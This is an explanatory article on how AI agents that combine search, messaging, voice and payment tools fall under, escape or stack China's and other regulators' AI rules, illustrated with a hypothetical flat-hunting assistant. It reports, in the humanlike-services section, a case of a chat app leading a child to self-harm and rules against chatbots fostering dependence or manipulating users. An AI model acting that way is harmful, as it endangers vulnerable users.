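# AI agents and rules written for separate technologies: how combined capabilities escape or stack legal categories

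## How agents combine capabilities, and how rules decide what they cover

An AI agent is an AI system that plans several steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software, with limited human involvement. Agents became ordinary commercial products in 2024 and 2025, and people now use them to write code, answer customers, fill in forms and order goods. Lawmakers in China, the European Union and the United States wrote many of their AI rules for narrower products, such as recommendation algorithms, generators of synthetic media, companion chatbots and search engines. An agent can work as several of these within an hour and then do something none of them does, such as pay a bill. Several rules may therefore apply to it at once, while some of its steps fall under no AI rule.

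### The parts of an agent

According to the European Commission's guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, and its general rules for AI systems and models apply to them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 products, does not propose a definition of agents. It includes products that can work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal (in practice, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions), change something outside themselves, and handle new and loosely described tasks.

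An agent is built around a general-purpose model, today a large language model, which has learned from enormous amounts of text and can do many tasks without retraining. By itself the model only returns text, so ordinary software runs it in a loop. The software sends the model the user's goal, a record of what has happened so far and a list of available tools, which are outside software the agent can call, such as a search engine, a mailbox, a payment service or a browser. The model returns either a message for the user or a request, in a fixed format, to run one of the tools. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model, which bases its next request on that result. The plan can therefore change partway through. If a search fails, for example, the model can try a different one. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, or pauses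 when the software asks the user for permission. Notes stored outside the model, called memory, let the agent resume a task days later.

An agent's tools limit what it can do to the world. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, sorts them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. An agent with no action tools can still mislead its user, but an agent can delete a database only if someone has connected it to one.

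### One task, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a company sells a flat-hunting assistant to the public. A nurse moving to a new city asks it for a two-room flat near her hospital, under a certain rent, by September. The model requests a search of listing sites, and the software returns forty advertisements. The model then requests the full text of the twelve that fit, and the task continues like this for several weeks.

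| What the assistant does | Tools it calls | Kind of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Searches listing sites and reads the advertisements | Search engine, browser | Searching |
| Puts the twelve flats in order for this user | None | Recommending |
| Writes to landlords and sends the messages | Mailbox | Generating text, then acting |
| Phones landlords who do not reply | Speech generator, telephone line | Synthesising a voice, then acting |
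| Chats with the user about the search, the move and her worries | Memory | Generating text |
| Books viewings | Calendar, landlords' booking pages | Acting |
| Pays the deposit | Payment service | Acting |

One model can serve every row, and the company can add or remove a row without building a new model. Abilities that a company can join and separate in this way are called composable capabilities. Some rows combine acts that a lawyer would want to keep separate. Writing a letter is generation, but sending it is an act towards a landlord who never agreed to deal with software. Real landlords might well not find out that an AI is involved. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing AI use by default for 21 of their 30 products, and only three products supported watermarks on generated media.

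Products on sale at the end of 2025 already did much of this. Seven of the 30 advertised form-filling, ordering or booking, and 20 accepted add-on tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. They handled payment differently. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for the user's approval at checkout, whereas Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, went ahead on its own once the user had started it.

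In Stein's data on 177,436 public tools from November 2024 to February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of MCP servers (packages of tools) that could make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 in thirteen months. But downloads mostly reflect what developers try out, and 90% were for software and IT work, so a flat-hunting assistant is still an unusual agent.

### What makes a rule apply

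Every legal duty has a trigger, the fact that makes it apply. A law on AI can use any of these, or combine them:

- A technology or service. Anyone who offers a synthetic voice, for whatever use, might have to tell listeners that it is synthetic. This is a technology-based rule.
- An intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider says a system is meant. The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on, among other things, systems for screening job applicants.
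- A capability, or the computing power that went into training as a stand-in for it. The AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train.
- An action. Software might need a person's confirmation before it moves more than a set sum of money.
- An entity. A bank needs a licence whatever software it runs.

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare general-purpose AI to a Swiss army knife. Knife laws also vary in their criteria. Some depend on the blade's form or size, and others on where someone carries the knife, the carrier's profession, or misuse.

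The triggers differ in when they can be checked. Before release, a regulator can establish which technologies a product contains, how much computation went into its model and which company is selling it. The provider has also stated the product's intended purpose by then, but customers may ignore it. An agent's actions can be checked only once it is running. This difference hardly mattered for a recommendation engine that only ever did one thing.

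### Escape, stacking and reclassification

An agent's step escapes when it triggers no rule. Suppose a country has two AI statutes, one on recommendation algorithms and one on synthetic media. The first covers the assistant's ranking and the second covers its telephone voice. Neither covers the deposit, although that is the step that can cost the nurse a month's rent. General law still applies, so payment rules bind her bank, and taking a deposit on a flat that does not exist is still fraud. But neither AI statute gives the company that built the assistant a duty covering the deposit, such as making the assistant ask before paying. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, a study of why law has trouble with technological change, Bennett Moses (2007) calls the wider problem under-inclusiveness, which arises when lawmakers write a rule without the new practice in mind and its wording leaves the practice out.

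Stacking means that several rules apply to one product at once. A single call from the assistant to a landlord may be covered by rules on synthetic voices, chatbots and unsolicited calls, as well as a data protection law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the EU rules that apply to an ordinary sales agent that drafts messages, posts content and manages advertising: the AI Act's transparency duties, the General Data Protection Regulation, the ePrivacy Directive and, if the agent publishes on online platforms, the Digital Services Act. Often stacking only creates extra work, since one sentence at the start of a call may satisfy two disclosure rules. It becomes a real problem when the duties conflict, for example when one rule requires the company to keep a recording of every synthetic call and another requires it to delete the landlord's data early. Bennett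 Moses counts such conflicts, in which a new thing fits more than one category and the categories have inconsistent rules, among the sources of legal uncertainty.

Reclassification is a change of legal category after release because the agent's tools, purpose or users changed. Suppose a letting agency buys the flat-hunting assistant and uses it to rank applicants instead of flats. The model and nearly all the code are the same, but the product now influences who gets a home. Coglianese and Crum describe a restaurant's chatbot that ends up answering questions about allergies. In Nannini and colleagues' mapping, a customer-service agent moves into the AI Act's high-risk class if a company builds it into decisions on credit or insurance. Reclassification can also happen without redeployment. If the nurse, alone in a new city, keeps talking to the assistant every evening after she has found her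 flat, it starts to look like a companion chatbot.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) trace much of the difficulty to the AI Act's unstated assumption that a system's boundaries can be drawn when it is deployed and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards.

### Counting the configurations

A legal category assigned to an AI product at release may not account for every configuration users can run. Suppose a company releases one model with ten optional tools that users can switch on or off independently. Each tool doubles the number of possible configurations, so the model has 2^10 = 1,024, from a bare chatbot to an agent with every tool on. Whoever assigned the category probably looked at a handful of these, and a user may later run a different one. Approval settings increase the number further. If each tool can be absent, present with the user's confirmation,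 or present without it, ten tools give 3^10 = 59,049 configurations.

The number of configurations doesn't tell us much about danger. Most of the 1,024 configurations differ in ways that shouldn't matter to lawmakers, such as whether the assistant can look up the weather. If only three of the ten tools matter for risk (telephone, mailbox and payments, perhaps), there are 2^3 = 8 cases worth telling apart, and each has 2^7 = 128 variants that a regulator can treat alike. Stein's evidence supports this view. Most action tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing files, and a large range of possible actions "does not itself constitute harm". A regulator could also avoid counting configurations by classifying the product by its most dangerous one, but this would burden people who never turn on payments.

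The count is too low in one respect, though, because it treats every tool as one ability, while a browser tool can search, write, book and pay wherever a website allows it. Such general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads in Stein's data. They are also harder to govern, because a browser can fetch a necessary file or malware, whereas a tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile. Some tools that are harmless alone become risky when combined. For example, an assistant that can both read the nurse's mailbox and phone strangers could pass on her medical history.

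### Technology-neutral and technology-specific law

Lawyers were debating rules of this sort long before AI agents came to market. Friedman (2001), in *Does Technology Require New Law?*, observed that technological change can alter the facts a law takes for granted and so make its categories obsolete, "even meaningless". Kaminski (2023), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, traces the problem to the setting policymakers imagine when they balance interests. Policymakers writing a law on companion chatbots probably imagine a person typing at a screen, not a landlord answering a phone call from an agent.

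The usual remedy is technology-neutral law, which specifies a goal or result rather than a device. A duty not to mislead the landlord covers the letter, the synthetic voice and any later technique, so a company cannot avoid it by switching techniques. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues against writing new statutes for each technological threat, because forecasts of technology are unreliable and early legislation has hidden drawbacks, including biased enforcement and industry capture of the regulator. It favours general common law, the principles that judges develop case by case.

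Bennett Moses illustrates the limits of technology-neutral rules with a rule that every car must have ABS, a particular anti-lock braking system. The rule favours one device over others that stop a car equally well, so a better rule sets a maximum stopping distance on a wet road. But that would exclude a future car that has poor brakes and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, even though it might save just as many lives. A more abstract rule would allow this car but fail for some stranger invention. The most abstract rule, "All must act so as to preserve human life", would never become outdated, but manufacturers couldn't learn from it what to build. She recommends drafting at the highest level of goal at which the rule still works in practice.

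Specific rules give certainty: if a synthetic voice must identify itself in the first sentence of a call, a programmer knows exactly what to do. They can also be fairer when technologies differ in relevant ways. Bennett Moses thinks it arguably right to restrict unsolicited faxes more than unsolicited emails, because the costs differ. Sometimes, too, legislators can agree only on a narrow rule. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, notes that people who praise neutrality mean several different things by it, and questions whether it achieves what legislators want. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats the choice as a trade-off between a law's durability and its certainty, in which the right balance depends on the rule's goal, how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need to know what the law requires. He would mix abstract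 and concrete rules at several levels of legislation and review them periodically.

Much of that debate was about one technology replacing another, as email replaced fax. An agent raises a different problem because one product does many things, and neutral drafting only partly solves it. Broad rules leave fewer gaps through which an agent can escape, but they do little to prevent stacking and may make it worse, because they overlap more. Bennett Moses points out that to keep new things from falling into two categories, a drafter would need both foresight and knowledge of every other law in the jurisdiction.

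Coglianese and Crum argue that detailed prescriptions fail because AI has too many uses for a regulator to write one set that fits them all. They doubt that performance standards or after-the-fact liability would do much better, since regulators would struggle to monitor and enforce them. They recommend management-based regulation, which requires a firm to study the risks of its own product, plan for them and follow the plan. For the flat-hunting assistant, such a duty would cover the deposit, and perhaps the letting agency's later use, without naming either.

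The approach depends on the firm's diligence and on a regulator who can tell a good plan from a bad one, and Coglianese and Crum call for well-funded, highly skilled regulators. It also guarantees nothing specific to the landlord who gets the call, whereas a short technology-specific rule gives him a right to know what is calling. A legislature can enact both kinds of rule. Bennett Moses proposes that the legislature set the broad goal and leave operational detail to an expert agency, which can amend an outdated rule faster. She notes, however, that agencies' jurisdictions begin to overlap when technologies converge, and the flat-hunting assistant could easily fall under separate regulators for telephones, payments, privacy and housing.

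## China: three technology rules on one assistant

China was the first country to bring into force detailed, binding rules on common uses of AI, and it wrote them one technology at a time. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, on synthetic media in January 2023 and on generative AI in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, drafted all three. Its main job has always been to control online content, so most of the duties that apply to the flat-hunting assistant in China concern what it writes, says or shows.

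### Recommendation algorithms

According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), the first rule began with Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. Toutiao let an algorithm choose each reader's stories, and by 2016 it had become the most popular news app in China. That December, its founder told a business magazine that it did not need an editor-in-chief. The ruling Communist Party had always been able to hold some person responsible for featuring a story, but at Toutiao an algorithm made that decision. State media attacked the app, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of it for three weeks. A second complaint surfaced in 2020, when a magazine described food-delivery riders running red lights to meet deadlines set by an algorithm. Advisers who worked on the draft rule told Sheehan that it protects such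 workers because of this article.

The final rule, the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the Recommendation Provisions), covers anyone who uses algorithmic recommendation technology to provide internet information services in mainland China. The CAC coordinates enforcement with the telecommunications, police and market regulation authorities. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), an English version from a Stanford project, a provider must tell users that it uses an algorithm and publish the algorithm's basic principles. It must let them turn off targeting by personal characteristics, or turn off recommendations altogether, and let them delete the tags it uses to profile them. It may not use a customer's habits to set unreasonably different prices.

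Services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must also carry out a security assessment and, within ten working days of launch, file details with the regulator, including the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. None of the three rules defines these phrases, which roughly cover services that could sway or organise large numbers of people. Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and apply only to providers that refuse to correct a fault or whose case is serious.

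### Synthetic media and generative AI

In February 2019 a Chinese internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a television drama, and the video went viral. That August a face-swapping app, Zao, became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. The CAC responded with a hasty rule on online video and audio, which Sheehan considers too vague to have settled much. It then issued the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services, which took effect on 10 January 2023.

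"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. The research institute of the technology company Tencent proposed the term in 2020 as a more neutral alternative to "deepfake" and described the technology's uses in entertainment, education and healthcare. Regulators adopted the term with an equally broad definition. Sheehan suspects that Tencent's report partly backfired, although the CAC may have planned a broad rule anyway. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has a translation of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). The definition there includes question-and-answer dialogue and text-to-speech, so a rule that began with face-swapping also covers the letters the assistant writes.

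Here the CAC works with the telecommunications and police authorities. Providers must verify users' real identities, for instance by mobile number or identity card, and review both what users enter and what the system produces. They must add a technical mark to the output, and a conspicuous label where it could mislead the public, for example with a synthetic voice or a chatbot that imitates a person. Tools that generate or edit faces or voices need a security assessment. Services with "public opinion" or "social mobilization" properties must also file.

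ChatGPT prompted the third rule. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) dates the CAC's draft to April 2023 and the final text, co-signed by six other central regulators, to 10 July. *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang) describes the rule's aim as reducing the risks of public-facing generative AI. The scope article, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), matches this aim. It covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, and excludes companies, universities and others that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public.

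Under the Generative AI Measures, providers are responsible for output as if they had produced it themselves. They must use lawfully obtained training data, sign an agreement with registered users, protect users' inputs and act when someone uses the service illegally. The Measures also repeat the requirements for labelling, filing and security assessment.

### Overlapping definitions

The drafters must have known that their rules overlapped. Article 2 of the Recommendation Provisions lists five types of algorithm: "generative or synthetic", personalised recommendation, ranking, search filtering, and dispatching or decision-making. A service that generated text for its users therefore already counted as a recommendation service in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The CAC published its draft on deep synthesis four weeks after it signed the Recommendation Provisions, and the same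 bureau seems to have written both.

The later rules also refer to the earlier ones. In CYRILLA's translation of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, providers follow the filing procedure in the Recommendation Provisions. The Generative AI Measures use the same procedure (Article 17) and take their labelling duty from the Deep Synthesis Provisions (Article 12).

Because of these references, a company does not have to follow three unrelated filing procedures or apply three unrelated labels. Some other duties appear in only one rule, so a company covered by all three must meet them all. The opt-out comes from the first rule, the identity check from the second, and the requirements for tagging training data by hand from the third. The CAC also publishes a list of generative AI services that have filed under the 2023 Measures, so one product may need to appear both on that list and in the algorithm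 registry.

### The assistant, step by step

Suppose the company offers its flat-hunting assistant to the public in mainland China, and the nurse uses it for the whole search.

| Step | Rules that cover it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Searches listing sites | Recommendation Provisions | Tell the nurse that an algorithm selects the results |
| Ranks twelve flats for her | Recommendation Provisions | Publish the basic principles; offer an opt-out; let her delete tags |
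| Writes to landlords | All three | Check her identity; review the text; label it |
| Phones landlords | All three | The same, with a label suited to sound, plus a security assessment of the voice tool |
| Chats with her | All three | Label the chat; protect what she types |
| Books viewings | None for the booking; all three for messages about it | No specific duty for the booking |
| Pays the deposit | None for the payment; all three for messages about it | No specific duty for the payment |

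The filing requirement could apply to the whole product if the assistant has "public opinion" properties, a term that is not defined. A private tool for finding flats seems unlikely to qualify, but a cautious company would probably ask the local regulator.

The phone call triggers the most duties, and they fall on more than one company. If the assistant's maker rents the voice generator from a supplier, the supplier is a "technical supporter" under the Deep Synthesis Provisions and has its own duties on security assessment and training data. If the generator edits a real person's voice, both companies must prompt the user to obtain that person's consent. The developer of the underlying language model may also count as a provider, because the Generative AI Measures cover services offered through a programming interface.

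A company can probably comply with both the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Generative AI Measures when it keeps records, though this takes more work. The Provisions require identity checks and stored logs, while the Measures protect users' inputs and usage records. The Measures forbid a provider from retaining records that identify users only if it does so "illegally", and a log that another rule requires is presumably legal.

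The opt-out fits the assistant badly. A news app still works after a user switches off personal recommendations, but the nurse asked for a flat near her hospital and under a certain rent, so a ranking that ignores her circumstances is useless to her. If she switches off ranking altogether, she gets forty unsorted advertisements. Her right to delete tags may be more useful, since the assistant's notes on her budget and workplace are much like a profile.

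The actions in the last two rows escape the rules. The rules cover generating a message, but pressing the button on a landlord's booking page or instructing a payment service does not supply content to anyone. The company must label the sentence in which the assistant tells the nurse that it has paid, but none of the three rules requires the company to ask her before the assistant pays.

A regulator could try to fit these steps under "dispatching and decision-making" algorithms. China Justice Observer gives the delivery platform Meituan's scheduling of gig workers' hours as an example of what the Recommendation Provisions cover, and scheduling has effects beyond the screen. But the definition covers algorithms that "provide information to users". A delivery rider receives an order as information on a phone, whereas a payment service that receives an instruction is not a user in any ordinary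 sense. Even if the argument succeeded, the company would owe the nurse little more than an explanation afterwards and liability under other law. Article 17 requires these when an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights.

The software may also escape the rules when a business uses it internally, such as a letting agency whose staff rank applicants with it. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, reads the scope article of the Generative AI Measures as excluding internal applications, so on that reading the Measures would not apply. The Recommendation Provisions have no such exclusion, but they apply only to internet information services, and a tool used only within an agency's office may not be one. If they did apply, the opt-out would belong to the software's user, the agency's clerk, so the nurse would have fewer rights over how the agency ranks her than over how her own assistant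 ranks flats.

### The 2025 labelling measures

By 2023 all three rules required companies to label generated content. The Recommendation Provisions required a provider that discovered unmarked generated content to mark it before spreading it further. The Deep Synthesis Provisions required technical marks and, for misleading content, a conspicuous label in a "reasonable" place. The Generative AI Measures required labeling in line with the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

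A single set of labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, and AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) reproduces them in English. According to Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025), the measures and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, implement the labelling duties in the three earlier rules. The measures require two kinds of label. An explicit label is one that people can see or hear, such as a line of text at the start, middle or end of a document, or a spoken notice or rhythmic sound in a recording. An implicit label is data inside the file that identifies the provider and the item. Social media platforms must look for the implicit label and warn readers when they find one. A company must also include its labelling material when it files an algorithm, which ties the measures to the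 common filing procedure.

The labelling measures standardized the form of the label but left the older duties in force. A company still has to read the definitions in the three earlier rules to find out whether the measures apply to it. The measures do simplify labelling for the assistant, because one notice in a letter can now meet the labelling duty under all three rules.

It is less clear that the notice will help the landlord. The measures allow the company to put a label for audio in the "interactive scenario interface" instead of in the sound itself, and on a phone call the only screen is the nurse's. If regulators accepted that, the landlord would not hear a label. A live call also leaves no file to carry an implicit label unless someone records it. Under Article 9, the company may give the nurse an unlabelled letter at her request, provided that its agreement with her explains her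 responsibilities and it keeps logs for at least six months. Article 10 requires users to declare generated content when they publish it through an online platform, but a private message to one landlord hardly counts as publication.

These gaps make sense given the problem the CAC had in mind. The law professor Zhang Linghan, cited in Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, says the rule is meant to limit false and harmful information and make content traceable. Labels that platforms can read should help with rumours, which, unlike a letter to one landlord, spread from platform to platform.

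### Filings and enforcement

According to the latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications had registered with a local CAC office, a lighter procedure for products that directly call a model whose developer has already filed. The flat-hunting assistant would most likely register this way. Products already on the market must display the name and the filing or registration number of the model they use.

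Registrations are growing much faster than filings. Yicai, a financial newspaper, reported totals of 988 filings and 598 registrations at the end of June (*国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026). Between May and October, new filings in each two-month period rose from 120 to 124 to 133, while new registrations rose from 68 to 133 to 224. Companies seem to be building many new products on a slowly growing set of models. The regulator can learn little from a register organised by model about which tools each product can use.

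Enforcement has concentrated on content and labels. Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the CAC made platforms remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items for missing labels. In April it acted against three ByteDance products: the video editor CapCut, the image and video generator Dreamina, and Catbox, where users chat with invented characters. According to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026), the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Generative AI Measures and the labelling measures for what was essentially one failing. The rules stacked in this case, but the sanctions were mild and included interviews with the regulator, orders to fix the problem and warnings.

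A national campaign against abuses of AI started the same month. Its first phase targeted missing filings and labels, among other things. Authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and removed over six million items, according to *中央网信办专项行动* (2026), the news site ifeng's copy of the regulator's announcement. In the second phase they removed another 5.61 million items and acted against some 49,000 accounts, as Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reported.

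Xinhua also lists seven groups of typical cases from the second phase, including fake disaster footage, face swaps of public figures and videos harmful to children. Agents appear by name in one group, because several had pornography in their cover images, profiles and conversations. The group closest to an agent's actions concerns accounts that promoted software for running social media accounts automatically and posting human-like comments. The complaint in that group was about fake engagement and floods of low-quality posts. No case involves an agent that bought, booked or deleted something by mistake.

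The labelling measures require app stores to ask whether an app provides generative AI and to examine its labelling material. Huawei also added a special review of filings and labels to its store during the campaign. But an assistant with correct labels and a valid registration number would pass this review even if it paid deposits without asking the user.

### The case for narrow rules

A defender of this method can point to its speed. The CAC went from public draft to final text in four months for the Recommendation Provisions, ten for the Deep Synthesis Provisions and three for the Generative AI Measures. Each rule also responded to a harm that people had already seen. The Chinese commentary *规范算法推荐 发展科技法理*, published in translation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, praises the Recommendation Provisions as a specific response to a prominent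 public concern.

Sheehan adds that the apparent disorder is often deliberate. Regulators issue a rule quickly, watch how it works, and then issue another that clarifies or extends it. The drawback is that early rules tend to be vague. The 2019 rule on video and audio, for example, didn't make clear which applications it covered. But the method worked for labelling. The duty appeared in crude form in 2019, spread across three rules, and ended up as one set of instructions supported by a technical standard. This is close to the periodic review that Koops recommends.

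The method works well wherever the assistant resembles something that had already caused trouble. The nurse can find out how the ranking works, and the company knows how to label a letter. Stacking makes some extra work for the company, but the cross-references keep most of it manageable.

The lack of a confirmation rule for the deposit is harder to defend. General law mostly helps the nurse after a bad payment, whereas a confirmation step would be easy to add and would prevent many of the losses. One could argue that the CAC, as a content regulator, should leave payments to general law, but its clause on delivery riders shows that it is not strictly confined to content. That clause came only after years of work by sociologists, a magazine exposé and a national outcry. If a duty to ask before paying had to go through the same process, many people would probably lose deposits first.

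Each rule for a new harm adds a definition that may overlap with earlier ones. Chinese regulators continued this approach in 2026 with measures on humanlike services and a policy on agents.

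## China in 2026: new categories for humanlike services and for agents

In April 2026 Chinese regulators issued binding measures on services that imitate a human companion, and in May they issued a policy on AI agents. The rules of 2022 and 2023 had barely covered either kind of product. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes the new documents as an attempt to close gaps that became obvious as agents and emotional chatbots spread. The flat-hunting assistant belongs partly in each group, because it listens to the nurse's worries and pays her deposit.

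### The measures on humanlike services

China's rules on humanlike AI services, like the earlier rules, followed a public scandal. In June 2025 Chinese media reported that an AI chat app had led a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services*, cite this case and several from the United States as background to the new rules. The CAC published a draft in December 2025. On 10 April 2026 it and four other agencies issued the final text, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Artificial Intelligence Anthropomorphic Interaction Services (here the Humanlike Services Measures), which took effect on 15 July.

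In City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), Article 2 of the Measures covers AI services for the public in mainland China that imitate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that involve sustained emotional interaction. Care, companionship and support all count, whether in text, images, sound or video. The December draft, which Han Kun quoted in January, required only emotional interaction, without the word "sustained". In its commentary on the final text, Han Kun reads the new word as excluding a single chat with a customer service bot but not long-term companionship.

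Article 2 also excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only if the service involves no sustained emotional interaction. A work assistant that consoled its user every evening would be covered, whatever its maker called it. The list therefore exempts nothing that the definition would otherwise cover, and mainly reassures companies whose products are plainly tools.

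Most of the duties concern the user's state of mind. A provider may not flatter users so much that they become dependent, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. It must tell them they are dealing with an AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and stop promptly when they want to leave. It may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. If it finds that a user is in danger of self-harm or faces a major loss of property, it must step in and notify the user's guardian or emergency contact.

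The Measures also partly address reclassification. A provider must carry out a safety assessment when it launches a humanlike service, and again when it adds humanlike functions, when new technology changes the service substantially, or when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A company that gives an existing assistant a personality therefore can't rely on its earlier paperwork. Fines are again low, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if a provider refuses to correct a fault or the case is serious, and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed.

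The older rules still apply, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) tells providers to keep complying with all three. Article 26 requires providers to go through the 2022 algorithm filing procedure again. Under Article 31, a humanlike service that covers health or finance must also follow those regulators' rules. Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026) warned, when the rules were still a draft, that the burden on makers of companions and chatbots could be significant.

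In April the CAC also published a draft on digital virtual humans, meaning AI characters with a recognisable face or voice, which would add another category. Han Kun gives the example of a lifelike companion robot for old people, which would be an emotional service, a virtual person and a physical machine at once, with no single rule covering all of its risks. The firm advises companies to ask whether a product keeps up an emotional relationship, whether it has an identifiable persona, and whether it senses and acts in physical space. These are sensible questions, but the answer to all three could be no for an assistant that spends money through a payment service.

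### How emotional is emotional?

Dong and Wang think "emotional interaction" is too vague to define a category. They suggest four signs that distinguish it from functional interaction, where people talk to a system to get something done. The exchange continues over many rounds, the system responds based on the user's history, its replies go beyond the task to offer comfort or company, and the main purpose is not to complete a task. A service need not show all four.

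The flat-hunting assistant shows the first two signs from the start, since it works for the nurse for weeks and remembers her budget and her hospital. It shows the third when she mentions that she is dreading the move and it answers kindly. It lacks only the fourth. The first two signs are weak evidence of a companion, because any competent agent would show them.

The two authors also propose a new Article 2, which would cover a service only if building or maintaining an emotional relationship were its "main function or feature". That would probably exclude the assistant. Coverage would also depend more on the product's purpose than on what happens between the user and the system, and a company could describe almost any companion as a productivity tool. The enacted wording is vaguer, but companies would find it harder to avoid by changing their marketing.

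### The July withdrawals

The Measures seem to have affected the market before they came into force. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that ByteDance's chatbot app Doubao told users on the night of Friday 3 July that its agent feature would close on 15 July. The next morning, Alibaba's Qwen notified its users that it would disable "humanlike interactive agents and user-created agent functions" on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July. Doubao let users view and export their conversations until 15 October, whereas Qwen's users would lose access to theirs at the shutdown.

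TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) describes the closed features as agent *creation* features. The "agents" were settings that turned the general chatbot into a named tutor, assistant, role-playing character or companion, with a fixed persona and tone. The companies made some and users made others. Few would have been agents in the stricter sense of having tools to act through.

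The new rule may not be the only reason these products were shut down. The timing points to it, as does Qwen's notice, whose phrase "humanlike interactive" is very nearly the legal term, but Doubao cited only "product function adjustments". In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the industry observer Liu Dingding suggests a mixture of compliance, fear of abuse by third parties and a wish to spend less on features that made little money. Platforms also faced pressure over content, separate from concerns about emotional dependence. On 26 June, Shanghai's internet regulator announced the removal of more than 14,000 non-compliant agents from platforms, including some that helped with sports gambling.

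The Measures most likely determined the timing and led the companies to decide against features they already valued little, but this is an inference from when events happened and the wording of one notice.

The companies also withdrew more than the Measures required. Doubao closed its whole agent feature, although a tutor that only explains algebra falls under the exclusion for education. Closing everything may have been cheaper than sorting the agents. When users write the personas, the provider can't tell in advance which algebra tutor will become somebody's confidant, so it would have to examine and monitor an enormous number of characters, most of which earn it nothing. Some users objected on the social media platform Weibo that they were losing a long-standing companion. Any rule aimed at dependence will cause this kind of loss for people who are already attached.

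Meanwhile the same firms were selling agents. The Global Times reported in June that ByteDance was launching a paid tier of Doubao with agent capabilities, and on 11 June Tencent Cloud announced a suite of "productivity agent tools" that included Tencent's chatbot app, Yuanbao. The May policy, which the newsletter Sinocism printed in Chinese and English, uses the word *zhinengti* (智能体) for agents, and app makers had used the same word for their chat characters. A headline about China shutting down AI agents in July 2026 was therefore misleading even though it used the right word, because the products withdrawn were characters that mostly talked, while software that could act stayed on sale.

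### The policy on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning body) and the industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The Opinions, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". This definition depends on what a system can do, whereas the Humanlike Services Measures depend on how it relates to its user. A Doubao character with a memory and a personality but no tools would not meet the execution requirement.

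Item 6 comes closest to addressing the gap over the nurse's deposit. It calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may take alone. Users must keep the right to know what the agent decides and the final say over it, and the agent may not go beyond what they have authorised. The document doesn't say which decisions belong in each category, so Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, was too generous when he told the Global Times that it "clearly defines the boundary" between agents and users. Under item 6, a company could defend either asking the nurse to approve each deposit or relying on one general permission given in September.

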